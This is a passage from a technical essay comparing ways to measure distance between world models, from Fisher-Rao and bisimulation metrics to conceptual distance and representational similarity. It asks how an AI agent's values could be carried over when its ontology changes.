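The distance also shows roughly how many tosses it takes to tell two biases apart. Tossing a coin $n$ times multiplies all the distances by $\sqrt{n}$, and telling the biases apart becomes fairly easy when the result reaches about 2. That takes roughly 100 tosses for the first pair and 18 for the second, although the approximation is crude for the second pair because the tosses are few and the coin is heavily biased.

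### What Chentsov's theorem singles out

Total variation and many other formulas also don't depend on parameters, so this property alone is no reason to prefer the Fisher–Rao distance. The usual reason is a theorem by the statistician Nikolai Chentsov about *sufficient statistics*, which are summaries of the data that keep everything relevant to choosing among the models under consideration. If we know how many of ten coin tosses came up heads, the order of the tosses adds no information about the coin's bias, so the number of heads is a sufficient statistic. A reversible renaming of the outcomes is also a sufficient statistic.

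Dowty (2017), in *Chentsov's theorem for exponential families*, gives the original version of Chentsov's theorem. Suppose we want a Riemannian metric, which assigns lengths to small steps, on every statistical model with finitely many outcomes. If replacing data with a sufficient statistic must never change a length, the metric must be the Fisher information metric multiplied by some constant.

A coin with bias 0.6 shows why so little freedom remains. After each toss, someone adds a random number to the report, chosen from three equally likely numbers after heads and from two after tails. This gives five possible reports, each with probability 1/5. Because the number gives no information about the bias, adding it must leave all lengths unchanged. The five reports are equally likely, so swapping any two of them leaves the distribution unchanged. Apart from the choice of unit, this symmetry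 permits only one measure of small steps, the sum of the squared changes in probability.

If the bias rises by $\delta$, three of the probabilities rise by $\delta/3$ and two fall by $\delta/2$, so the squared changes sum to $5\delta^2/6$. Splitting every outcome into $k$ equal parts divides this sum by $k$, so we multiply it by the number of outcomes to keep lengths the same. This gives $25\delta^2/6 = \delta^2/(0.6 \times 0.4)$, which matches the Fisher information. The same method works for any bias that is a fraction, and the result extends to other biases by continuity.

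The original theorem assumes a finite number of outcomes, and *The uniqueness of the Fisher metric as information metric* (2013) adds that Chentsov defined the metric only where every outcome has a positive probability. Dowty describes a later version by Ay and colleagues that covers continuous data but requires invariance under all sufficient statistics, including discontinuous ones. Bauer and colleagues required invariance only under smooth, reversible changes of the data, but their metric must cover every smooth positive density on a compact space of two or more dimensions. Dowty points out that a particular family of models might still have its own natural metric that does not extend to so large a space. His own theorem partly addresses this by starting from a single exponential family, a class that includes the coins and the normal distributions, and considering only repeated sampling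 from it and the standard summaries of the samples.

The theorem's ruler for small steps is unique only among Riemannian rulers, and only up to the choice of unit. Sufficient statistics also leave total variation unchanged, but the theorem doesn't apply to it because it isn't Riemannian. The two measures can rank pairs of models differently, as they do for a single toss of the coins.

The Fisher–Rao distance between two models also depends on which family of models the path between them may pass through. Suppose two forecasts of tomorrow's temperature are both normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 degree and means 10 degrees apart. If the path may pass only through normal distributions with that standard deviation, the distance is 10. If the standard deviation may vary along the path, the distance is 5.59. If the path may pass through any density, the distance is 3.14.

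An invariant distance also ignores how far apart the outcomes are. Suppose one forecaster is certain that it will be 20 degrees tomorrow, another is certain of 21, and a third of 40. The total variation between any two of them is 1, its maximum, and the divergence is infinite. Chentsov's class of recodings includes every reshuffling of the outcomes, so an invariant distance can't reflect that 21 is closer to 20 than 40 is. The result that an invariant distance can only separate same from different therefore holds for observations as well as models. Forecasts that are certain of different weather states are also all at distance 1, so they have no order for Miller's vocabulary to reverse.

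### Description length without a chosen parameter

The same geometry appears in the *minimum description length* principle, which selects the hypothesis that allows the shortest combined description of the hypothesis and the data. A hypothesis that gives the data probability $P$ allows the data to be coded in $-\log_2 P$ bits. According to *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle*, the early form of the method had no comparable principle for describing the hypotheses. For example, someone sending a frequency estimated from $n$ observations could round it to the nearest $1/n$ or the nearest $1/\sqrt{n}$, and the total description lengths would differ.

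The refined form of the principle stops sending hypotheses separately. For each possible data set $x$, take the highest probability that any member of the family gives to it, $P(x \mid \hat\theta(x))$. These maximal probabilities add up to more than 1, because each data set gets to choose its own favourite member. Dividing by their sum turns them into a single distribution, and the cost of doing so is

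$$\mathrm{COMP}_n = \log_2 \sum_x P(x \mid \hat\theta(x))$$

bits, whatever the data turn out to be. No other code has a smaller worst-case cost relative to the best-fitting member. The parameter $\theta$ serves only to pick out that member, so switching from bias to log-odds changes nothing.

For ten tosses of a coin with unknown bias, this cost is about 2.22 bits. If three tosses come up heads, as in an example from *Introduction to minimum message length inference* (2022), reporting the number of heads takes about 4.13 bits, which is this cost plus the 1.91 bits needed under the best-fitting bias of 0.3. One can read the cost as the logarithm of the number of distributions that the data could tell apart, which for ten tosses is between four and five.

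With many observations, the cost approaches

$$\frac{d}{2} \log_2 \frac{n}{2\pi} + \log_2 \int \sqrt{\det I(\theta)}\, d\theta,$$

where $d$ is the number of parameters. As *Higher-order asymptotics for the parametric complexity* (2015) explains, the integral is the volume of the family as measured by the Fisher information. For a coin it is the Fisher–Rao distance from bias 0 to bias 1, which is $\pi$, and the formula gives 1.99 bits for ten tosses, not far below the exact figure. Jeffreys's prior spreads probability evenly over this volume.

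The method removes the parameters because someone has already supplied the family of distributions and the number of observations. Within a family, refined description length has no constant that depends on a reference machine, but it does not determine which families to consider.

### Merging histories with the same future

Unlike models of a coin, richer world models have hidden states, and two of them can make the same predictions with different hidden structure. It would help to have a standard form that is identical for any models that make the same predictions.

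The Myhill–Nerode theorem of the 1950s gives a standard form for machines that accept some strings and reject others. Two beginnings of a string are equivalent if every possible continuation is accepted after both or rejected after both. If there are finitely many classes of equivalent beginnings, a machine with one state for each class can accept exactly the right strings, and no machine can do so with fewer states. Any other machine of that size that accepts the same strings is identical except for the names of its states.

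Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, proved a counterpart for probabilities. They put two histories of observations in the same *causal state* if they lead to the same probabilities for all future observations. Suppose a rainy day is always followed by a dry one, and a dry day is followed by rain with probability 1/2. Only the most recent day affects the forecast, so there are two causal states. One third of days are rainy, so remembering the current state takes 0.92 bits on average. A forecaster who also tracks whether the number of dry days since the last rain is odd or even has three states and needs 1.53 bits on average, but predicts no better.

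They proved that any set of states that predicts as well as the causal states must subdivide them, like the forecaster's odd and even days. No equally predictive set needs less memory, and any set that needs the same amount matches the causal states one for one. The only exceptions concern histories whose total probability is zero. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) restates the result with the condition that the current state and the next observation must together determine the next state. Without that condition, smaller models can exist. For example, a model with two hidden states can generate some processes that have infinitely many causal states.

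The proofs also assume that the probabilities are known exactly, that time and observations are discrete, and that the statistics do not change over time. The predictions have to cover futures of every length, because a model can forecast tomorrow perfectly while merging two histories that lead to different forecasts for next month.

Causal states determine when two models should be at distance zero, since models with the same predictions reduce to the same minimal machine. But comparing these machines is a poor way to measure small differences. Suppose the chance of rain is 0.5 after an odd number of dry days but 0.5001 after an even number. The forecaster now needs all three of its states, and the required memory jumps from 0.92 to about 1.53 bits, although the forecasts have barely changed. A distance based on the minimal machines would be large for this small change.

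### Bisimulation metrics

Computer scientists met the same problem with *bisimulation*, a test of whether two states of a process behave alike. Two states pass if they yield the same observations and lead to equivalent states with the same probabilities. In *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012) objected that the test requires exact agreement between numbers that usually come from experiments, and replaced it with a distance that varies smoothly with those numbers.

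Their setting is a process with a finite set of states, in which an agent chooses actions and receives rewards. Let $R_a(s)$ be the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $P_a(s)$ the resulting probabilities for the next state. The distance between two states $s$ and $t$ satisfies

$$d(s, t) = \max_a \big[\, \alpha\, |R_a(s) - R_a(t)| + \beta\, W_d\big(P_a(s), P_a(t)\big) \big],$$

where the weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ add up to at most 1. $W_d$ is the Kantorovich distance. Imagine each distribution as a pile of sand spread over the states, with $d(u, v)$ as the cost of carrying a unit of sand from $u$ to $v$. The Kantorovich distance is the lowest cost of turning one pile into the other.

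Because $d$ appears on both sides of the definition, we solve it by setting every distance to zero and applying the formula repeatedly until the values settle. Suppose state $s$ leads with probability 0.5 to a state with a permanent reward of 1, and otherwise to one with a permanent reward of 0. State $t$ does the same with probability 0.6, and neither $s$ nor $t$ yields any reward itself. With weights of 0.1 and 0.9, the distance between the two permanent states grows from 0 to 0.1, then 0.19, then 0.271, and approaches 1. The distance between $s$ and $t$ therefore approaches 0.9 times the 0.1 difference in probability, or 0.09. Under exact bisimulation, $s$ and $t$ would simply be different. To compare two world models, we can treat them as separate parts of one large process and measure the distance between their starting states.

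Total variation is the Kantorovich distance with all different states one unit apart, as Ferns and colleagues note. The Kantorovich formula would give sensible distances between the three forecasters of 20, 21 and 40 degrees if we supplied the distances between states in degrees, but those distances between states would then be part of the encoding. A meteorologist who measured temperature on another scale could get different ratios between the forecasters' distances.

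Rewards cause a deeper problem. An agent that wants to know how much its model has changed, so that it can decide what should happen to its values, can't use a distance that already contains those values. In one example from Ferns and colleagues, all four states become equivalent when none of them yields a reward, whatever else distinguishes them. The diamond-making agent would have the same problem, because its old utility function returns zero throughout the new physics. A distance built on that function would be zero between any two states of the new model.

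Bisimulation metrics don't require a reward. According to *Bisimulation Metrics are Optimal Transport Distances, and Can be Computed Efficiently* (2024), bisimulation began as a way to decide whether any test could distinguish two processes by the labels they generate. *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) treats rewards as one more observable that has to match. If we replace the difference in reward with a difference in what the agent observes, the formula compares only predictions.

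### What a predictive distance still takes as given

Someone has to choose the alphabet of observations, and the distance depends on that choice. A model of carbon with nuclei and one without might assign the same probabilities to everything a webcam can show, but very different probabilities to the readings of a mass spectrometer. Adding an instrument never reduces the total variation between two models' predictions. If the agent replaces its sensors at the same time as its model, the old and new models no longer share an alphabet, and someone must specify which new readings correspond to which old ones.

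The distance also depends on how it weights different times. Suppose one revision changes only tomorrow's forecast, and another changes every forecast from the fiftieth day onwards. If each day counts 0.9 times as much as the day before, the first revision affects 10 per cent of the total weight and the second about 0.6 per cent. With a factor of 0.99, they affect 1 per cent and 61 per cent, so the second revision becomes the larger change. Omitting the weights isn't neutral either, because total variation over an infinite sequence of tosses puts any two coins with different biases at the maximum distance of 1.

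Finally, the comparison covers only certain actions. Suppose that in one model falling air pressure moves the needle of a barometer and also brings rain, while in another the needle itself brings the rain. The two models make the same predictions for an agent that only watches, but different ones if the agent pushes the needle with a finger. In *Physically Viable World Models*, Thorpe, Tretiakov and colleagues (2026) built tests of this type for AI systems. The tests keep the visible scene fixed and vary the hidden physics, so physical systems that look identical behave differently when something acts on them.

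*How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, a 2026 position paper, states that such differences can be learned from records of past behaviour only if the records include the relevant actions and nothing unrecorded influenced both the choice of action and its result. If either condition fails, someone has to try the actions out. Allowing every conceivable action is not obviously right either. The bisimulation formula takes the largest difference over all actions, so one outlandish action that nobody will ever take can make the distance between two otherwise similar models large.

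These choices are easier to defend than a choice between "rainy" and "minnesotan", because every agent has some sensors and actions, and which ones it has is a fact about the agent. They make the distance relative to that agent, which is acceptable if the aim is to measure how much that agent's picture has changed.

### Equal predictions about different things

The main objection is that people often care about things that the predictions don't settle. Suppose a ship full of colonists travels so far that no signal from it can ever return. In one model the colonists live for centuries after the last signal, and in another they die the next day. Both models make the same predictions about everything people at home could observe, whatever those people do, so any predictive distance between the models is zero. Yet someone deciding before the launch whether to pay for better life support may care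 a great deal which model is true.

If values must stay the same whenever the distance is zero, this person has to value both outcomes equally. Requiring continuity would then rule out caring about anything beyond one's own observations. That would amount to defining utility over percepts, a proposal de Blanc rejected.

To measure its revisions, an agent shouldn't have to adopt the substantial philosophical position that a difference nobody could ever observe is not real. The model in which the colonists live is simpler, because it applies the same laws everywhere. This may be a good reason to believe that model, but it doesn't determine how far apart the two models are. It seems better to take a large predictive distance as showing that the agent's picture of the world has changed a lot, but not to take a small one as showing that the things it cares about have stayed the same.

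Research suggests that the gap between predictions and contents also occurs in AI systems, not just in the case of distant spaceships. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated sequences of planets moving around a sun. The model had 109 million parameters and learned to predict the next position. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 would mean no error.

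They then tested whether the network had also learned Newton's mechanics, in which positions, velocities and masses determine what happens. They trained it further on small sets of examples of a new task and looked at how it generalised. If it relied on Newton's quantities, it should treat orbits alike when those quantities are alike, but it often treated such orbits differently. When they trained it to predict the strength of gravity and searched for a formula that fitted its answers, they found a different wrong law for each of five samples of solar systems. One of these laws made the force depend only on a cosine of a cosine of one body's mass. A comparison model that received the true quantities yielded Newton's law every time.

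Part of the explanation may be that a planet's mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun, while the force on the planet is proportional to that mass. A network could therefore predict paths very well without representing the mass, which is required to calculate the force.

The team ran a similar test on the board game Othello, using networks trained on 20 million games. The networks' preferred moves were legal at least about 90 per cent of the time. One score measured whether a network treated two sequences of moves alike if they led to the same board. Another measured whether it treated them differently if they led to different boards. A perfect score on each was 1. The trained transformer scored 0.70 on the first and 0.62 on the second, while an untrained one scored 0.71 and 0.84. Networks trained to reconstruct the board often produced a wrong board that still allowed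 exactly the right set of next moves.

The Othello result supports the objection less than it seems to. Two boards with the same legal moves now will usually allow different moves later, so they belong to different causal states, and a distance that covered the whole game would separate them. The Othello networks seem to have merged positions that have the same legal next moves. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) describes a similar problem with street networks, where models that predict single steps almost perfectly still produce impossible routes.

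Two follow-ups from 2026 dispute the conclusion about orbits. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment and argued that the extra training destroyed the knowledge it was supposed to reveal. They left the trained network unchanged and looked for a weighted sum of its internal activity that matched the force. On 50 test sets with unfamiliar conditions, the correlation with the true force was 0.91. The same method applied to the raw positions reached only 0.45, and after the extra training the correlation was 0.05. The examples for that training all had a star of the same mass, and the network lost much of its information about speed and distance while learning from them. In a simulation of supernovae, the extra training instead overstated what the original network contained. It reached a correlation of 0.71, although the original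 network had predicted badly and held little trace of the quantity being tested.

Both results can be correct because the two teams asked different questions. A network can contain information about force without using it when it learns something new. Vafa and colleagues had already raised this objection to such readouts, and added that the results depend on how one describes the state. Earlier researchers had got different results for Othello depending on whether they described each square by its colour or relative to whose turn it was. Readouts therefore have the same problem with encodings, since a weighted sum finds a quantity only if the network stores it in roughly linear form, whereas the Othello scores depend only on which sequences lead to the same board.

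Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attributed part of the original failure to how the positions were entered. The first team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. Liu's team used continuous coordinates with some added noise, and trained transformers that differed in how many past positions they could use. With two past positions, a weighted sum of the network's internal activity matched the force with an $R^2$ of about 0.999 and the measurements of the orbit's ellipse with about 0.9. With a hundred, the figures were about 0.9 for the force and 0.998 for the ellipse. The two-position network worked more like Newton, computing forces from moment to moment, while the hundred-position network worked more like Kepler, fitting an ellipse and continuing the curve.

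Both kinds of network learned from the same orbits and did the same job, though the Kepler-like networks predicted somewhat better. A distance between their predictions measures this modest gap in accuracy. Someone whose values were about forces would first need to know what, if anything, in the Kepler-like network corresponds to a force, and to find out they would have to match the hidden parts of one model with those of the other.

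## Distances that search for the best translation between models

To match the hidden parts of two models, someone has to translate between them, and some translations fit better than others. This suggests a general recipe. Choose a class $\mathcal{T}$ of permitted translations and a measure $e$ of the error that each one leaves. The distance between models $M$ and $N$ is then the smallest error that any permitted translation achieves:

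$$D(M, N) = \min_{t \in \mathcal{T}} e(t; M, N).$$

These distances are attractive because the search finds how the two encodings correspond, so nobody has to specify this in advance. The information distance is one of these distances, but it allows only exact translations and measures their length.

The distance between two weather states can depend heavily on which translations are permitted. Here the error is the number of conditions on which the states still differ after translation. The distance between "hot, rainy, windy" and "cold, dry, still" is 3 if the only permitted translation leaves every word unchanged, but it falls to 0 if translations may also replace words with their opposites.

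### Counting the concepts that separate two theories

*Distances Between Formal Theories* (Friend, Khaled et al., 2018) applies the recipe to theories written in formal logic. A translation replaces each basic predicate of one theory with a formula of the other and leaves words such as "not", "and" and "there is" unchanged. Two theories are *definitionally equivalent* if translations in both directions turn theorems into theorems, and if translating any formula there and back gives a formula provably equivalent to the original.

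A one-concept step adds one new predicate, possibly with axioms about it, without creating any new theorem in the old vocabulary. The reverse step removes a predicate. *Conceptual distance* is the smallest number of steps from one theory to the other. Moving between definitionally equivalent theories does not count as a step. If no finite series of steps connects the two theories, the distance is infinite.

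Miller's recoding of the weather does not affect this distance. Suppose two theories have no axioms, and one uses the words "hot", "rainy" and "windy" while the other uses "hot", "minnesotan" and "arizonan". "Rainy" translates into the second vocabulary as "hot if and only if minnesotan". Translating that back gives "hot if and only if (hot if and only if rainy)", which is equivalent to "rainy". The same holds for "windy", so the distance between the two theories is zero.

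Unfortunately, conceptual distance also ignores disagreements about the weather, because it depends only on how many states each forecast leaves open. A translation that replaces every word with its opposite turns the theorems of "hot, rainy, windy" into those of "cold, dry, still". Replacing only some of the words gives the other complete forecasts, so all eight are at distance zero from one another. "It will be hot" and "it will be rainy" are also at distance zero, because each leaves four states open. A new predicate can split each open state into at most two, so if one forecast leaves $m$ states open and another leaves $n \geq m$, they are $\log_2(n/m)$ steps apart, rounded up.

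The distance is more informative about physics. Friend and colleagues showed that classical and relativistic kinematics, the two theories of how observers and light signals move, differ by one concept, absolute rest. Adding this concept to special relativity means choosing any observer who moves without accelerating and calling everyone who is stationary relative to that observer "at absolute rest". This adds no theorem in the old vocabulary, since every model of relativity contains such an observer. Koen Lefever and Gergely Székely had already proved that the enlarged theory is definitionally equivalent to classical kinematics. Classical kinematics also allows observers who move faster than light, but removing them leaves a theory definitionally equivalent to the original.

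The logician Hajnal Andréka conjectured that adding any other classical concept that isn't already definable in relativistic spacetime would also bring back everything classical. Madarász, Stannett and Székely (2025) proved this in *On Andréka's Conjecture that special relativity is the only possible conceptual reduct* for spacetimes built from four real coordinates. Their relativistic spacetime has one basic relation, which holds between two events if a light signal can connect them. Their late classical spacetime adds simultaneity.

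The proof compares symmetries, which are ways to reshuffle events without changing the basic relations. Among spacetimes of this kind, one with more definable concepts always has fewer symmetries. Relativity has symmetries that change which events are simultaneous, and classical spacetime lacks them. Madarász and colleagues showed that no group of symmetries lies strictly between the two, so there is no intermediate theory for an agent to adopt.

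### Packing many concepts into one

Conceptual distance counts every concept as one, however complicated it is. In most theories it even counts several concepts as one. Suppose a theory has two predicates, $R$ and $S$. We can define a relation $B$ that holds of $x$, $y$ and $z$ if either $y = z$ and $x$ is $R$, or $y \neq z$ and $x$ is $S$. Setting $y = z$ in $B$ then gives $R$, and setting $y \neq z$ gives $S$. This works in any world with at least two things, and repeating it combines any finite number of concepts into one.

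For theories with finite vocabularies that rule out a world of one thing, Friend and colleagues concluded that the distance can only be 0, 1, 2 or infinite. In *Conceptual Distance and Algebras of Concepts* (2024), Khaled and Székely extended the result to all complete first-order theories, meaning those that settle every statement in their vocabulary. They treated the concepts of a theory as an algebra and counted how many elements must be added to generate a larger one, a measure introduced in *On the networks of large embeddings* (2021). The count takes so few values for logical theories because one relation can encode many others. Between finite-dimensional vector spaces over the same field, by contrast, it equals the difference in their dimensions.

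A distance of 1 between two complete theories means that one has all the concepts of the other and more, while a distance of 2 means that each lacks a concept the other has. Khaled and Székely give the example of two worlds of three things. In one, the things are linked in a path, and in the other, arrows run round them in a circle. Neither pattern can be defined from the other, so the distance is 2. The result about kinematics therefore means that classical physics has all of relativity's concepts, but relativity lacks some of the classical ones. It doesn't show that the change was small, because adding a thousand new relations could also give a distance of 1.

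Infinite distances are common too. The complete theories of two finite structures with different numbers of elements are infinitely far apart, as with the cyclic groups of orders 5 and 7 that Friend and colleagues mention. By this measure, an agent that discovers a corridor has five places instead of four has made an infinitely large revision.

One response is to change which translations add no distance. *Are General Relativity and Teleparallel Gravity Theoretically Equivalent?* (2024) ranks the main standards of equivalence from strictest to loosest as logical, definitional, Morita (which also lets a translation define new kinds of object) and categorical. At the loose extreme, *Found in Translation* (2025) describes a standard under which the theory of groups is equivalent to the theory of topologies, though mathematicians regard the two subjects as importantly different. If all translations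 allowed by that standard added no distance, the distance between these two theories would be zero.

### Matching the distances inside two models

Geometry offers a more finely graded comparison, provided that each model already has a distance between its own states. The *Gromov–Hausdorff distance*, named after the mathematicians Mikhail Gromov and Felix Hausdorff, matches the states of one model with those of the other so that every state has at least one partner. It then looks for the pair of matches whose inner distances disagree most. If $R$ is the set of matched pairs, the distance is

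$$\tfrac{1}{2} \min_R \max_{(x, y),\, (x', y') \in R} |d_M(x, x') - d_N(y, y')|.$$

Unlike the Kantorovich distance, the *Gromov–Wasserstein distance* does not use distances between a state of one model and a state of the other. It gives each state a weight, such as its probability, which can be divided among several matching states, and it averages the disagreements instead of taking the largest. When the weights are probabilities, states that the agent rarely visits count for little.

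Both distances depend on the choice of inner distance. The table gives the Gromov–Hausdorff distance from a corridor of 4 places to corridors of 5 and 500 places, for three inner distances.

| Distance inside each corridor | From 4 to 5 places | From 4 to 500 places |
|---|---|---|
| Number of moves | 0.5 | 248 |
| Fraction of the corridor's length | 0.125 | about 0.17 |
| 1 between any two different places | 0.5 | 0.5 |

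Discovering 496 extra places in a corridor is an enormous revision if we measure distance in moves, but only slightly larger than discovering one if we measure it in fractions of the corridor's length, because both discoveries replace a coarse picture of the corridor with a finer one. Counting moves has the advantage that the number comes from the model itself and doesn't depend on what the places are called. But if an agent got a motor with shorter steps, all its distances would grow.

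Allowing any matching also hides differences. For example, Tichý's and Miller's distances apply to the same eight weather states. If every state must be matched with itself, the two distances differ by 2 on eight of the 28 pairs of states, so the result is 1. If any matching is allowed, the result is 0, because Miller's recoding matches the two cubes and preserves every distance.

An agent that wants to carry its values from one model to another needs the matching between them as well as the distance. In the corridor example, the matching that preserves left and right and the matching that swaps them tie for the lowest error. An agent whose goal is to stand at the right end would end up at opposite ends depending on which matching it used.

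### Rotating and stretching a network's representations

Researchers who compare neural networks face a similar choice. A network turns each input into a list of numbers, called its representation. To compare two networks, we can show both the same inputs, collect the representations in matrices $X$ and $Y$ with one row per input, and compute

$$\min_Q \lVert X - YQ \rVert,$$

where $Q$ ranges over the permitted transformations. Distances of this type, with $Q$ limited to rotations and reflections, are known as *shape metrics*.

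Suppose one network places four inputs at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and a second network does the same but stretches the first axis tenfold. If $Q$ can be any linear map, it can divide the first axis by ten, and the distance is zero. If $Q$ can only rotate or reflect, the best choice is to leave the points where they are. Two of them are then 9 units from their counterparts, which gives a distance of $\sqrt{162}$, or about 12.7. Scaling both sets of points to the same overall size reduces the distance to 0.67, where the maximum is about 1.41.

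Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues report in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) that researchers disagree about which translations a distance should ignore. Many measures ignore all linear maps, but Simon Kornblith and colleagues argued for ignoring only rotations and reflections, because the relative sizes of a network's activations matter for its task.

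Nielsen's team instead let the predictions determine the class. They studied networks, including most language models, whose last step gives an output $y$ the probability

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(f(x) \cdot g(y))}{\sum_{y'} \exp(f(x) \cdot g(y'))},$$

where $f(x)$ represents the input and $g(y)$ represents the output. Applying an invertible linear map to every $f(x)$ and a compensating one to every $g(y)$ changes no probability. Conversely, if the representations fill the whole space, two networks with identical predictions must be related by such a map. For this layer of these networks, then, someone who wants a distance to ignore exactly the recodings that leave predictions alone has no further choice about the class.

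### Close predictions and dissimilar representations

Trained networks almost never make identical predictions, so in practice it matters whether networks with close predictions also have linearly related representations. Nielsen and colleagues proved that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two such networks can be as small as we like while no linear map relates their representations. In their construction, each possible output $y$ has a vector $g(y)$ with its own direction, and the second network shuffles which outputs are neighbours. For every input, both networks still give most of the probability to the same output. Lengthening the vectors $g(y)$ makes the networks more confident, which shrinks the small probabilities on which they disagree towards zero.

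In a simulation, lengthening these vectors from 3 to 18 reduced the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001. Throughout, the representations scored about 0.001 or below on a measure of how well a linear map could relate them, where 1 is perfect.

Two networks trained to classify small photographs showed a milder version. One placed trucks between cars and ships, the other between cars and horses, and the linear measure was 0.55. Their test losses were almost equal, at 1.19 and 1.18, but the divergence between the networks was above 1.1. This case therefore shows that networks can perform about equally well and still differ internally, which is a weaker claim than the theorem's.

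A different predictive distance does guarantee similar representations. In *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) compared models' logits, the scores $f(x) \cdot g(y)$, centred to average zero for each input. They proved that if the typical difference in logits is small enough, a linear map must approximately relate the two models' representations. The divergence bounds this *logit distance* only weakly. If every output has a probability of at least $\tau$, the squared logit distance is at most $4(\ln \tau)^2/\tau$ times the divergence. When $\tau$ is one in 10,000, that factor is about 3.4 million.

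They then trained student networks to imitate teacher networks, judging success by either the divergence or the logits. On an artificial task with seven categories, all the students classified 99.9 per cent of inputs correctly. The linear measure was 0.58 for students trained on the divergence and 0.999 for those trained on logits. In another test, the teachers' representations of bird pictures also encoded an attribute such as the colour of the crest. A linear readout of the students trained on the divergence recovered this attribute little more often than the 3 per cent expected by chance. The students trained on logits preserved much more of it, although they were somewhat worse at naming the birds.

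Neither predictive distance depends on how a network encodes its inputs, but the two treat events that both networks give very low probability differently. A fall in probability from one in a million to one in a billion adds almost nothing to the divergence, but changes the logarithm of the probability as much as a fall from one half to one in 2,000. It is reasonable to ignore this change when studying the next prediction, but not when studying how the network groups its outputs, because differences between very small probabilities carry that information.

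Nielsen and colleagues also proved something close to the guarantee an agent would want for its values. If a linear formula recovers a concept from one network's representations, another linear formula can recover it from the second network's, with an error of at most a constant times the squared logit distance. The constant depends on the concept. It can be large, making the guarantee weak, when the concept lies along directions that hardly affect the predictions.

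### Translating an agent's states

The search for a best translation that de Blanc proposed for ontological crises applies to models with finitely many hidden states. In each model, an action $a$ moves the current state to a new one with probabilities $T^a$, and each state produces observations with probabilities $A$. The old model has subscript 0 and the new one subscript 1. A map $\varphi$ assigns each new state a probability distribution over old states, and a map $\psi$ does the same in the other direction. The search looks for the pair that minimises

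$$\sum_a \Big[ D(T_1^a \,\|\, \psi T_0^a \varphi) + D(T_0^a \,\|\, \varphi T_1^a \psi) \Big] + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0 \varphi) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1 \psi),$$

where $D$ adds up the Kullback–Leibler divergences for all states. The product $\psi T_0^a \varphi$ means translating a new state into the old model, acting there, and translating the result back. This should give nearly the same prediction as acting in the new model directly. The agent then values each new state at the average value of the old states that $\varphi$ assigns to it.

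In de Blanc's test, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four places and wants to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and it sees whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. It then learns there are five places. The program started from random maps between the two models, improved them in small steps, and reached several different local optima. The best of ten runs matched the new ends with the old ends, the new second place with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It divided the new middle place about equally between the old second and third places. The translated goal is still to stand at the right end.

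The error left by this translation could serve as a distance, although de Blanc used it only to choose the maps. It is about 6.9 in natural logarithms, nearly all of it from predicted moves. That seems more sensible than the infinite conceptual distance between the two corridors, but it depends on allowing probabilistic translations. If $\psi$ had to send each old place to a single new one, it would miss at least one of the five new places. The translated model would then give zero probability to moves that actually lead there, and the error would be infinite. Total variation would keep the error finite, so the result depends on how error is measured as well as on which translations are allowed.

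Renaming the states of either model leaves the minimum unchanged, but adding states that don't affect the predictions can change it. The forecaster who needlessly tracks odd and even dry days has three states but makes the same predictions as the one with two. No translation between their models brings the error to zero, because predictions that pass through only two states can't exactly reproduce the moves among three. De Blanc's measure therefore depends on differences in hidden structure that don't affect a predictive distance, whether or not those differences matter to anyone.

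### How far the probabilities have to move

*Underlying model of an imperfect morphism* (Stuart Armstrong, 2021) starts with a given translation between two models. Each model assigns probabilities to a set of possible worlds, and the translation is a relation that links worlds in one model to worlds in the other. The translation is exact if a single distribution over linked pairs reproduces both models' probabilities. Both models can then be partial views of one underlying reality. If the translation is inexact, the distance is the smallest total change in the two models' probabilities that would make it exact. One can change only the old model, treating the new one as correct, or divide the change between them in any proportion.

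For example, suppose an old model gives rain and dry weather probabilities of 0.5 each, and a new model gives drizzle 0.2, storms 0.4 and dry weather 0.4. If we link rain to drizzle and storms, and dry weather to dry weather, the new model gives rain a total of 0.6, compared with 0.5 in the old one. To make them agree, we have to raise the old probability of rain by 0.1 and lower that of dry weather by 0.1, a total change of 0.2. But if we also link dry weather to drizzle, because light drizzle can count as dry, the models agree without any change and the distance is 0.

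Adding links never increases this distance. If every old world is linked to every new one, the distance is always zero, because we can combine the two sets of probabilities as if they were independent. A search over all relations would therefore find a perfect translation between any two models. Armstrong avoids this by treating the relation as part of the description of the crisis, so someone must already know which new worlds correspond to which old ones.

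Armstrong proposes the measure as a guide to how severe an ontological crisis is in practice, and points out that it doesn't register a completely different way of seeing the world. The distance can also be small because the models differ only in improbable situations, which is reassuring only while those situations remain improbable. Classical and nuclear physics make the same predictions about most of what happens in a kitchen, but an agent that believes in nuclei can build a reactor, and its old values may give no guidance about what happens inside.

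### Choosing the class of translations

Searching for the best translation can show how far apart two models are, not just whether they differ, because the translations rearrange states or words *inside* each model rather than renaming whole models. They also have to respect something in the model, such as its theorems, its moves or the distances between its states. So the corridor of five places can be closer to the corridor of four than the corridor of 500 is, even though the places have no fixed names.

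Two models are at distance zero whenever an allowed translation fits perfectly, so choosing the class of allowed translations amounts to deciding which differences are only notation. If the class is too narrow, models that differ only in vocabulary are counted as different, and if it is too wide, models that make opposite forecasts are counted as the same. Penalizing complicated translations by their program length would make the boundary less sharp, but the distance would again depend on the choice of reference machine.

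One way to make the choice less arbitrary is to base it on what an agent can do. Tegmark (2026), in *Defining the mathematical family tree with a minimal programming language*, describes four such classes for mathematical structures. An observer who can't see labels can't distinguish structures that differ only in their labels. An observer who can also combine measurements doesn't need to distinguish the integers with zero, addition and subtraction from the integers with subtraction alone, because $x - x$ gives zero and $x - ((y - y) - y)$ gives $x + y$. The third class adds the ability to check whether two results agree and act on the answer, and the fourth adds the ability to search all the elements.

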